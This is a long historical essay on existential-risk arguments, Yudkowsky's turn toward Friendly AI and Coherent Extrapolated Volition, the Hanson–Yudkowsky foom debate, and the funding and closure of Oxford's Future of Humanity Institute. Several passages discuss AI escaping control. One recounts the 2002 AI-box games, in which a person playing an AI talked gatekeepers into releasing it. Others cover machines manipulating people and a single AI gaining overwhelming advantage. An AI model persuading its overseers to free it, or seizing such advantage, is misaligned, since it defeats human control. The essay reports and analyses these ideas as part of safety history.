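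His simplest model assumes a constant risk, *r*, in every century and a constant value, *v*, for every century that people survive. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the expected value of all future centuries gives *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the total is four centuries' worth of value, because people will probably not last much longer than that.

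If someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged, the expected value rises to *v*(1 − *r* + *fr*)/*r*, a gain of *fv*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, raises the value of the future from 4 to 4.1 centuries. If the constant risk is 2 per cent, the same proportional cut raises it from 49 to 49.1. The gain is a tenth of a century in both cases. A higher risk gives people more to reduce, but it also shortens the future they are saving, and the two effects cancel exactly. As Thorstad points out, even abolishing all risk this century would add no more than *v*, the value of one century.

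If the value of each century grows steadily, the gain rises to *fv*/*r*. But this gain is smaller when the risk is higher, so a pessimist has less reason to reduce risk than an optimist does.

Taking one percentage point off a constant risk of 20 per cent cuts it by a twentieth, which is worth five years of present value, compared with Bostrom's figure of ten million years. Five years of everything humanity values is still a great deal, and it could easily justify spending on asteroid surveys or vaccines. But it doesn't support the claim that reducing existential risk matters more than almost anything else.

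In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) added that writers often calculate with the wrong kind of risk. According to a *Summary* of the paper, they consider reductions in the cumulative risk over the whole future, when what people can affect is the risk in a particular century. If an action makes survival for a billion years one percentage point more likely, the chance of surviving that long must afterwards be at least 1 per cent. A billion years is ten million centuries, so even a 1 per cent chance of surviving them all requires the average risk per century to stay below about one in two million. A reduction of one percentage point may seem modest, but it can presuppose that risk will be extremely low for almost all of the future.

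The usual reply, known as the time of perils hypothesis, is that risk is high now but will soon fall to a lasting low level. Anyone who gets through the dangerous period then has a long future ahead, and *r* no longer cancels out. Thorstad's model, with the risk allowed to change and the value of each century held constant, gives the following gains from cutting this century's risk by a tenth:

| Risk this century | Risk afterwards | Gain, in centuries of value |
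|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% for ever | 0.1 |
| 20% | 1% | 2 |
| 20% | 0.01% | 200 |
| 20% | 20% for nine more centuries, then 0.01% | 27 |
| 20% | 20% for 49 more centuries, then 0.01% | 0.1 |

The gain becomes astronomical only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper puts the requirement at fewer than fifty centuries of high risk, followed by a risk of less than 1 per cent a century, with each century more valuable than the last. Thorstad examined three arguments for expecting this and found none convincing.

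His critics have questioned whether a constant high risk is any better supported. A reader replying to Thorstad's post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggested that people will spend more on staying alive as they become richer and smarter, and will keep reducing the risk as long as the benefit exceeds the cost. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity's surviving for a billion years. This is a good reply, because even someone who gives the 0.01 per cent row of the table only a one-in-ten chance of being right should expect a gain of about twenty centuries, two hundred times what the constant-risk model gives. But the lower the chance, the more the case depends on an unlikely possibility with an enormous benefit, and Bostrom himself saw unresolved problems with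 that kind of reasoning.

So the argument needs positive reasons to expect lasting safety, and Bostrom offered several in 2013. Once people have self-sustaining colonies in space, a disaster on one planet cannot kill everyone. At technological maturity, there are fewer dangerous technologies left to discover. And a mature civilisation would be superintelligent, or would have superintelligent advisers, so it could foresee dangers and plan against them. Transhumanists in the 1990s had hoped for these same developments, and Bostrom now used them as premises about safety. But colonies are no protection against a hostile superintelligence, as den Otter had pointed out in 1999. Superintelligent advice is probably the strongest reason, but it assumes that people have already survived the creation of superintelligence.

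Reaching Bostrom's conclusion without relying on these technologies requires another way to keep humanity safe for millions of centuries. Permanent institutions that monitor everyone and suppress dangerous inventions might provide one, but Bostrom warned that they would create very significant existential risks of their own, because a repressive regime could use the same powers to stop humanity's development permanently.

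## Why did Yudkowsky stop trying to hasten the singularity?

In January 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to create a superintelligence by 2010, preferably by 2005, and let it decide what to do next. He did not treat surviving its creation as a separate problem. By 2008 he was still a transhumanist, but he thought that anyone who created a superintelligence without first working out how to give it the right goals would probably kill everybody.

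### "As fast as possible"

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he told the extropians about his essay *Staring into the Singularity*. In the announcement, *Sites* (1996), he offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Tim Freeman objected to this advice the same month.

*Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the arithmetic that opens the essay. Suppose computing speeds double every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the research. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes a year, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, when the speed becomes infinite. No real machine could reach infinite speed, and the calculation assumes that research needs only thought. A chip factory that takes a year to build still takes a year, however quickly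 its designers think. But Yudkowsky's main point required only minds far beyond ours. He thought people could not comprehend such minds, and he considered it futile to discuss life after the singularity.

By January 2000 Yudkowsky had written *The Plan to Singularity*, which proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gained to do so again. He thought no single project could afford to write one. Volunteers would therefore develop the core as open-source software, as they had developed Linux, and companies would adopt it because it made programming cheaper. The companies' improvements would go back into the project, which would finally rent supercomputers to run what he called the Last Program. If governments tried to regulate AI, he argued, the project should resist or evade them, moving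 to Australia or even China if necessary.

The deadline again came from nanotechnology. He defined failure as any event that sterilises the Earth and so prevents the singularity for ever.

*The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) was for the people who would carry out such a plan. Yudkowsky redefined "Singularitarian", which had meant someone who believes that a singularity will happen, to mean someone who thinks a singularity is desirable and works towards it. He excluded anyone who wanted a private singularity. A person who hoped to be the first upload and leave everyone else behind, much as den Otter had proposed on the extropians' list, was at best a "posthumanist".

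He also opposed suppressing technology, including nanotechnology, though he believed it would inevitably lead to a very short war across the whole planet. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against nanotechnology would soon lead to one against AI. Transhumanists who disagreed about which technology was deadly would also waste their strength sabotaging each other. And he could not rule out that AI would need hardware that only nanotechnology could make. (In 2025 he and Nate Soares called for an international ban on superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.)

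Yudkowsky considered the possibility that a superintelligence might kill everyone, which he called a "Shiva-Singularity". He wrote that humanity might share even that goal, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war.

### An institute for building AI

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. A note in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he last modified in April 2001, refers to the institute's creation in July 2000, though some histories give 2005. The institute stated on early tax forms that its mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Its founders meant to build this AI, and they treated research into its dangers as part of the engineering.

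The institute soon dropped much of the plan. Yudkowsky now thought that a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had assumed, so a private team could design it without open-source volunteers or a new industry. This made the project more practical, but it also meant that a few people would choose the goals of a machine they expected to transform the world.

Much of the discussion took place on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in early 2000. The name refers to level four on his scale of "shock levels", which ranks technologies by how strange they seem to people. Level four is for people who can discuss the singularity without alarm. Members of SL4 were supposed to take for granted such things as life extension and space colonies, which a newcomer to the extropians' list might still have been arguing about.

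### Why he trusted a greater mind

In September 2008 Yudkowsky described his mistakes in a series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The posts are now on LessWrong. He wrote them years after the events, and in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he says that he does not trust his memory and finds his old writings too painful to reread. But the surviving texts from the time mostly support his account.

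In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky traces his trust in intelligence to his parents, who told him that experience mattered more and that he would see the truth of Judaism when he was older. He concluded that people who belittled intelligence did not understand it. As a teenage transhumanist, he thought it unfair that some people had more intelligence than others and wanted technology to give everyone more. When someone said that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he took this for denial. He had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, so he was sure that superintelligence would bring "supermorality".

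In 1997 he turned this trust into an argument. Suppose that life has meaning with probability *p*. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. If it has some, let building one be worth *B* and not building one be worth *N*. The expected advantage of building is then

*p*(*B* − *N*) + (1 − *p*)(0 − 0) = *p*(*B* − *N*).

Yudkowsky thought he could ignore the chance that life is meaningless, because it changes the size of the advantage but not its sign. He took *B* to be greater than *N* because he thought a superintelligence could discover the meaning of life, which humans had failed to do for millennia. On this view, anyone who warned that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity was saying either that doing so was right or that nothing was right, in which case building the machine was not wrong either.

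The argument leaves out the case in which some things are right but the machine does not care about them. Bostrom had raised that case with Yudkowsky in December 1998. Ten years later, Yudkowsky concluded that he had thought of "should" as something that compels any mind that understands it, without noticing that this was an assumption. He also saw that zero had no special role in the sum, since the terms cancel just as well if every outcome is worth a hundred.

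According to *My Best and Worst Mistake*, Yudkowsky had refused on principle to define intelligence because he had seen researchers define it as something easy, build that, and declare success. But without a definition, the word could mean both the ability to take stars apart for raw material and the wisdom to know whether to do so.

His post *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) shows that evidence could have done little to change his mind. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He wrote that his dedication to the singularity was "fairly unaffected" by whether the probability of such outcomes was 0 or 90 per cent. He reasoned that people would either be upgraded or die, as all earlier generations had.

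Discovering the danger of nanotechnology had not slowed him down either. In *Raised in Technophilia* he recalls growing up on books that defended science against prophets of doom, and assuming that anyone who said technology had risks as well as benefits wanted to regulate it. In 1997 or 1998 he heard fellow technophiles claim that defence against nanotechnological weapons would be easy. While arguing against them, he realised that all intelligent life from Earth might die out. This gave him a new reason to pursue his existing plan to build AI, which he now thought he had to do before anyone developed nanotechnology.

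### From contingency plan to requirement

Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for superintelligent AI designed so that its goals stay good for humanity. According to a summary of *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, a post of 24 September 2008, he first considered it as a contingency plan. *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he revised in April 2001, shows that the contingency was there being no ultimate good. In that case, he would choose what he called Apotheosis, in which every human being grows without limit in mind and strength and lives forever. But he still thought it "probably true" that a superintelligent being would be super-ethical, and he refused to hope for any future that went against the ultimate good.

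He set out how to build such a machine in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Much of the work is about how an AI's psychology would differ from a human's. People who are hit want to hit back because evolution gave them that reaction, but a machine would have no such urge unless its design produced one. Yudkowsky therefore thought the rebellious robots of fiction were a poor guide to how an AI would behave. His central design idea was that the AI should treat the goals its programmers gave it as evidence about what they were trying to specify, not as the final word, so that it would welcome correction. This answered his own 1998 objection that small errors in the first formulation of a machine's values might grow.

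Once Yudkowsky was working on the contingency plan, he could doubt the main plan without giving up the whole project. His doubt grew slowly, and he recalled that even in 2002 he was not certain the 1997 plan would have failed. Over the next few years he reached three conclusions that ruled it out.

The first was that intelligence and goals are independent. He had assumed that a superintelligence with no particular values would reason its way to the right ones. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he describes how he had avoided thinking about where the machine would get its procedure for discovering morality. It would have that procedure only if its builders wrote it, or wrote something that would produce it. Bostrom later stated the general claim as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.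 Some people who disagree with Yudkowsky about the size of the danger accept this. The economist Bryan Caplan, answering a list of Yudkowsky's premises, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

One plausible objection is that nobody could write a complicated final goal into a machine by hand, so the machine would have to learn its goals, and learning what to aim at is close to reasoning about what is worth aiming at. But this doesn't restore the old confidence, because a machine can learn exactly what people value and use the knowledge to manipulate them. Somebody has to design it to act on those values.

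The second conclusion was that few of the goals a machine could have would preserve what humans value. A machine that wants only paperclips could use people's atoms to make them, without hating anyone. Goals that are nearly right are dangerous too. In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagined a mind that shares nearly all human values but lacks boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever, leaving a future with almost nothing we would call worthwhile. The number of bad goals does not by itself show that builders will choose one, since they don't pick goals at random. The risk depends on how accurately they can give a machine the goals they intend, and how much harm a small error would do. The boredom example illustrates the harm but leaves open how accurate builders could become.

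Yudkowsky's third conclusion followed from the first two: building the machine quickly, without a solved design, would be fatal. He had not refuted his old reason for hurrying, that weapons built with nanotechnology might come first. But he had decided that it made no difference, because a machine with the wrong goals kills people however good the excuse for building it early. "The apocalypse does not need to be fair to you," he wrote in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he says he finally understood that people could do everything they were supposed to do and nature could still kill them.

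The builders might be able to keep the machine locked up and examine its goals before letting it act. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested part of this idea with two people who were sure that no AI could talk them into releasing it. He played the AI and typed messages to each opponent, who played the gatekeeper and could keep refusing for the agreed two hours. Both let him out. The wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* objects that the transcripts have never been published, so nobody else can judge how he did it. The two games show that people can overestimate their resistance to persuasion, but they are weak evidence about how a real laboratory would behave.

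Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised a practical objection in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He argued that someone who tries to solve Friendliness without a concrete design for an AI will probably overlook important things, and will probably finish after somebody else has built a powerful AI. The reply was that there is no point in getting there faster without knowing that the plan ends well. That is right about any single builder, but it doesn't answer Legg's second point. Yudkowsky could not make other people stop racing, and a careful team that finishes second has not protected anyone.

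### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed what goal builders should choose for the machine. He wrote that the machine was better described as a "Really Powerful Optimization Process" than as an intelligence, which shows how far he had moved from expecting it to have moral insight. He predicted that the text would be out of date within about a month, then added that this had happened in two days, though the text was still roughly right.

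He did not want programmers to write a list of values. The machine would instead work out what humanity would want under better conditions, in roughly these steps:

1. It starts with the people who exist, and studies their minds to find out what they want.
2. It corrects their mistakes of fact. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for B.
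3. It extrapolates further. It asks what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together".
4. It keeps track of how reliable the result is. An extrapolation may be unpredictable, or contradict itself, or end so far from the person's present views that he could hardly understand it. Yudkowsky called these *spread*, *muddle* and *distance*.
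5. It looks for places where the extrapolated wishes of different people agree. It needs much more agreement to steer humanity into one narrow future than to rule something out.
6. It acts on the agreement it finds. This may include replacing the whole procedure with another, so the programmers settle only how the process begins.

The proposal resembles David Lewis's test of what people would want to want, which Bostrom had used in *Transhumanist Values*. But while Bostrom hoped that a wiser humanity would one day make the major choices itself, Yudkowsky wanted a machine to predict what those choices would be.

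The third step is the transhumanist one. People who think faster and are closer to what they wished to be have undergone a kind of enhancement, even if only in the machine's calculation, and the machine gives their judgement more authority than ours. The procedure doesn't protect the human body or lifespan as they are now, but it doesn't require posthumans either. If humanity's extrapolated wish were to stay human, the machine would act on that wish, so a person can accept the procedure without sharing Yudkowsky's hopes about the result.

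In 1998, Yudkowsky told Bostrom not to build human values into a superintelligence. By 2004, he agreed that the machine's goals must come from humans. To avoid the rigid definitions he had warned about, he proposed that the machine derive those goals from actual human minds.

This avoids writing the values down, but somebody still has to define precisely what counts as a person, a wish and a fair extrapolation. Yudkowsky wanted people's wishes to determine the method of extrapolation too, but they can't determine the first method, because the machine needs one to find out what people would prefer. People's wishes might also conflict. If a devout believer and an atheist both knew more and thought faster, their wishes might converge, or each might become better at defending what they already believed. If they disagreed on everything important, the machine would have little to do.

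### The same hopes by a slower route

In *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that transhumanism is ordinary humane values without the exceptions. Nearly everyone would pull a six-year-old girl off a railway track or cure a 45-year-old man of a debilitating disease. A transhumanist would do the same for someone aged 95 or 120. Likewise, if it is good to protect a boy from a disease that would lower his IQ from 120 to 110, it is good to raise his sister's from 110 to 120, provided there are no side effects. People who disagree need a rule for when life and intelligence stop being worth having, and Yudkowsky thought such a rule would be more complicated and harder to justify.

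The argument works best for death and disease, because a person who wants to save anyone who is dying is already committed to saving people of any age. The argument is weaker for deeper changes to the mind, because someone may value remaining recognisably the same person, which is not an arbitrary exception.

He also kept asking what people would do with such long lives. *Singularity Fun Theory*, from January 2002, addresses the fear that eternal life would be dull unless people altered themselves to enjoy carving table legs for a thousand years, or stimulated their own pleasure centres. In a long series of posts from December 2008 and January 2009, he argued that a good future would offer new and harder challenges, real relationships, and room for people to live by their own efforts. He was more cautious about the means than he had been as a teenager. In *Growing Up Is Hard* (2009), he warned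 that the parts of the brain evolved to work together, so improving one could drive a person mad.

Yudkowsky kept his transhumanist hopes but changed his mind about how to reach them. In 2000, he ranked Apotheosis below whatever a superintelligence might find to be the ultimate good, and he was prepared to let humanity die for that good. By 2009, he no longer believed in a good that could justify this independently of anything humans value. Apotheosis, once his fallback, had become his aim, and he was less willing to give up human beings for their successors.

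The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did more than anyone to popularize the singularity, saw much less need to stop and solve a problem first. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* he argued that technological progress is exponential and that the rate of exponential growth is itself increasing. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he put the singularity in 2045 and expected people to have merged with their machines by then, through tiny devices linking their brains to far more powerful computers. He knew that AI could be dangerous, but he reasoned that it would reflect our values because it would grow out of many separate efforts and become part of us, in our bodies and brains.

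Yudkowsky grew to dislike what the word "singularity" had come to mean. He wrote that the kind he worked on had "little to do with Moore's Law", the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He meant Good's intelligence explosion, in which an AI rewrites itself. Merging with machines can protect human values only if people's minds improve about as quickly as AI does, but he had already argued in *The Plan to Singularity* that AI was easier to develop than enhanced human intelligence. If that is right, the first superintelligence will have only the human values its designers manage to give it.

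### The debate with Hanson

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on *Overcoming Bias* about whether one AI could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought a single AI, built by a small team, could go from modest abilities to overwhelming superiority in weeks or even hours. They called this sudden leap "foom," and Yudkowsky's institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

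Hanson, an economist, agreed that growth could speed up enormously, and pointed out that it had done so before. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under hunting and gathering, about every thousand years under farming, and about every fifteen years after the Industrial Revolution. Another change on that scale could bring the doubling time down to weeks. But farming and industry had spread beyond the places that first adopted them. The first industrial countries became rich, and others copied them, traded with them and caught up. He saw no good reason why AI should leave one project in control of everything.

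Hanson made the point with an imaginary company called UberTool, which tells investors that it has found a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to sell nothing at first, improve its tools in secret, and eventually take over much of the world economy. Hanson asked how much anyone should bet on it. A real example was Douglas Engelbart's team, which developed the computer mouse in the 1960s as part of a plan to build tools for building better tools. The team's inventions were important, but it did not outgrow the rest of the world, because it relied on outsiders for most of what it needed and most of its discoveries spread to others.

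Hanson also thought that intelligence consists largely of many separate pieces of knowledge and skill. If so, no single insight would make a machine vastly better at everything, and developers could buy or copy most of the pieces from each other. A project that tried to produce every piece itself would fall behind those that traded.

Yudkowsky thought that Hanson was looking at the wrong part of history. In *The First World Takeover* he went back to the origin of life, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the previous nine billion years. Almost everything in the universe outside one tidal pool was irrelevant to how it went. His other example was the human brain. It differs from a chimpanzee's by a fairly small number of genetic changes, yet humans went to the Moon. Better brains had not made evolution any faster at redesigning brains, and humans had never been able to rewrite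 their own. An AI that could rewrite the program it thinks with would remove that limit.

This was the old argument from *Staring into the Singularity* with software in place of chip speed, and it too depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier by more than the problems get harder. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear reactor, in which a chain reaction dies away if each fission causes slightly less than one more on average, and grows if it causes slightly more. The comparison explains how a small change could have an enormous effect, but it gives no way to tell whether a particular AI's improvements would grow or die away. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was relying on abstractions, such as "recursion", that nobody had tested against other cases. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky finally listed his positions without trying to justify them.

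Much of the case for Friendly AI holds even if Hanson is right, because a machine could still be intelligent and have terrible goals. But its builders would no longer need to get everything right on the first attempt, because other AIs and people could resist it, bargain with it, or learn from its failure.

Hanson also worried that if people believed in a sudden leap that would give the winner everything, they would have a reason to treat every rival as a mortal enemy. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky had tried to remove that reason by giving the builders' wishes no more weight than anyone else's, so that it would not matter who built the machine. But a rival would have to trust that the builders had given the machine only that goal.

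## How did the movement get its own institutions and money?

*Overcoming Bias*, the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about a sudden leap in AI, began in November 2006 as a project of people around Bostrom's new institute at Oxford. Earlier that year, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had held its first large public conference in California. Both organisations grew on money from outside the transhumanist associations. An IT entrepreneur's gift to Oxford University paid for Bostrom's institute, and Silicon Valley donors supported Yudkowsky's. Both later received millions from a foundation inspired by effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good.

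### James Martin's gift to Oxford

In 2005 James Martin, who had made his fortune in computing, gave Oxford more than £70 million, the largest gift in the university's history at the time, according to the journalist Tom Ough (2025) in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*. Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in the philosophy faculty, heard of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's development office. A small part of the gift paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, initially for three years. Staff used to say that Bostrom had won Martin over at a dinner by talking about existential risk and transhumanism, but Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

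Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom knew from the extropians' list, was one of his first researchers. Robin Hanson became a research associate, and Eric Drexler joined in 2011. People who had discussed uploading and nanotechnology as enthusiasts now had an academic base, which they shared with colleagues from other backgrounds, such as the philosopher Toby Ord.

At first the institute mostly studied human enhancement. Its first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, examined the ethics of improving people's mental abilities. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the history he wrote as the institute closed, that it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they felt strong pressure to write papers other academics would recognise. Some of the work was done mainly to bring in money. In a LessWrong comment that Sandberg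 quotes, someone at the institute explained that it had too few private donors and had to "chase academic funding pots".

In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays on asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism, nanotechnology and other dangers. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on AI and spoke at the accompanying conference, which James Hughes also attended. The term "global catastrophic risk" is broader than "existential risk" because it includes disasters that humanity could survive and still reach a posthuman future. Specialists in volcanoes or insurance could therefore contribute without taking a position on what humanity should become.

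The institute turned to AI partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised. While Bostrom was writing it, the institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety. It also held a conference on AI in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis spoke about his new company, DeepMind. Ough reports that Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI, called the book the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Readers like Altman could take Bostrom's warning seriously and still want to build the technology, and Ough suggests the book may even have made them more aware of how powerful AI could become.

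### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

The Singularity Institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and concentrated on the risks of AI. In 2006 it held the first Singularity Summit with Stanford University. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped pay for it. The *San Francisco Chronicle* described the summit as a "coming-out party" for transhumanism, so the public could still hear the institute's warnings alongside the older movement's hopes.

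Yudkowsky blogged about mistakes in reasoning as well as AI, first on *Overcoming Bias*, which later became Hanson's personal site, and then on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of it in 2009. A network called the rationalist community formed around these writings and gave his institute an audience that had not come through the extropians. Readers could arrive with an interest in probability or cognitive bias and encounter the argument about superintelligence later.

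The institute remained small, and in 2011 it worked out of four apartments in downtown Berkeley. In December 2012 it sold the Summit, its web domain and the name "Singularity Institute" to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. The next month the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The sale left the word "singularity" with Kurzweil's side of the old disagreement about its meaning. The institute's new name described what its staff studied, without implying a prediction about the future.

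### Effective altruism's recruits and money

Ord had come to charity through an argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. If you would ruin your coat to save a child drowning in a pond, Singer argued, you should also give up the price of a coat to save a child far away. Ord compared health programmes in poor countries and found that their cost-effectiveness differed by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who chose carelessly could lose 99 per cent of the good the money might have done. In 2009 he met William MacAskill, then a graduate student, for coffee in a graveyard. They talked for five hours and later founded Giving What We Can, whose members give a tenth of their income to effective charities.

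Someone who looks for the most good per pound, and counts future people equally, will find Bostrom's sums about the size of the future hard to ignore, even with no interest in ageing, uploading or posthumans. This reasoning led many effective altruists to move from global poverty to existential risk. They called the underlying view longtermism, which holds that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Sandberg writes that effective altruism in turn changed how the Oxford institute chose its topics, and that its staff looked for work where they could make the greatest "counterfactual impact", meaning the difference between what happens if they act and what would happen if they didn't.

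Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found two more institutes. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started in 2012, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Oxford institute's administrator, became its founding executive director. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, began work in 2014. It brought together AI researchers and people worried about AI at conferences in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar in California, and made its first round of research grants in 2015 with money from Musk.

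The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The sums below show how much difference its funding made. The Oxford figures come from Sandberg's history and the MIRI figures from the grant announcements.

| Recipient | Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Martin School, first grants | 2006–2012 | £1.3m |
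| Future of Humanity Institute | Martin School, future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2m |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9m |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76m |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8m |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m |
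| MIRI | Open Philanthropy | 2019 | $2.1m |
| MIRI | Open Philanthropy | 2020 | $7.7m |

Open Philanthropy's two grants to the Oxford institute came to £14.9 million, about three and a half times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had provided in the institute's first decade. The EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* gives a consistent total of more than $20 million by July 2022, citing the foundation's database. But the institute could not use all of this money. Much of the 2018 grant depended on successful hiring, and Sandberg says a large part of it remained unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process appointments and later froze them.

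Open Philanthropy's money also let the staff choose what to work on. Amlin had paid them to study whether insurers who all relied on the same models might fail together, a useful question but not close to Bostrom's main interests. At its peak, shortly before the pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff, including teams on AI governance and biological risk, and it ran a two-year programme for young researchers and scholarships for doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. Some people who spent time there, including Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, later helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback.

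Another effective altruist, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, began giving on a large scale in 2022. His Future Fund supported many longtermist projects before his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt later that year and the fund dissolved.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine how people, money and ideas sustain one another in this network. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They look at four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research on AI safety, and prize competitions. To show how these fit together, they imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job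 building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers from the same forums. By then the community has shaped both her career and the evidence she uses to judge whether its concerns are justified.

This is a plausible account of how a movement with few members could gain influence in companies, universities and government. It also identifies a real danger, because people who recruit, fund and review one another may miss a shared mistake. But Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth and did not compare it with others. Many academic fields also train their own recruits and award their own prizes, so the study can't show whether AI safety is unusually closed. The way people came to believe something also doesn't settle whether it is true. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Hendrix writes in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of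 Power* that the issue's editors were concerned that a few industrialists constrain what computer scientists can publish about AI.

### Why Oxford closed the institute

In 2020 the philosophy faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring, so it could not replace the researchers who left. Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 one researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the decision to close the institute from an IT worker who wanted his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

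Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". An administrator once counted 308 emails sent to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the spread of the virus, and he found a donor willing to fund its expansion. He told Ough that the university could not easily accept the grant, partly because the money would have paid outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

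The university has said much less. In a short statement, it said that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided to close the institute, whose contribution it recognised. It sent Ough the same statement when he asked detailed questions. Bostrom says officials told him that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

Most of the evidence comes from the institute's side, but its own people don't put all the blame on Oxford. Sandberg admits the institute put too little effort into university politics and kept an informal structure for too long. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and putting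 his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but said it set the institute back by about a year.

Two scandals followed the freeze, so they cannot have started the conflict, but they may have made the institute harder to save. FTX's collapse in 2022 embarrassed effective altruists generally. In January 2023, Bostrom published his 1996 email about race with an apology, because he had heard that the critic Émile Torres was likely to publish it. The university suspended him and investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, officials also said that the email had nothing to do with the institute's closure.

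The faculty does not seem to have objected to the subject. The Global Priorities Institute, which employed MacAskill, also studied large questions about the future, and it outlasted Bostrom's institute. Ough describes it as less zany and easier for other academics to understand. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new laboratory in the philosophy faculty for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing.

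Some of the faculty may have thought poorly of the research. Carla Zoe Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, told Ough that much of it was low quality. She also objected to treating AI, disease and climate change as separate risks, because the same institutions and incentives produce them. Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risk at another think tank, thought the institute had backed its public prominence with significant research. But the long dispute over hiring, grants and rules is better documented than any dispute over the quality of the work.

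### What became of the transhumanist organisations

The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, when its board declared its mission essentially complete. In 2008 the World Transhumanist Association began calling itself Humanity+. Hughes continued to run the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. None of the three employed nearly as many researchers as the Oxford institute.

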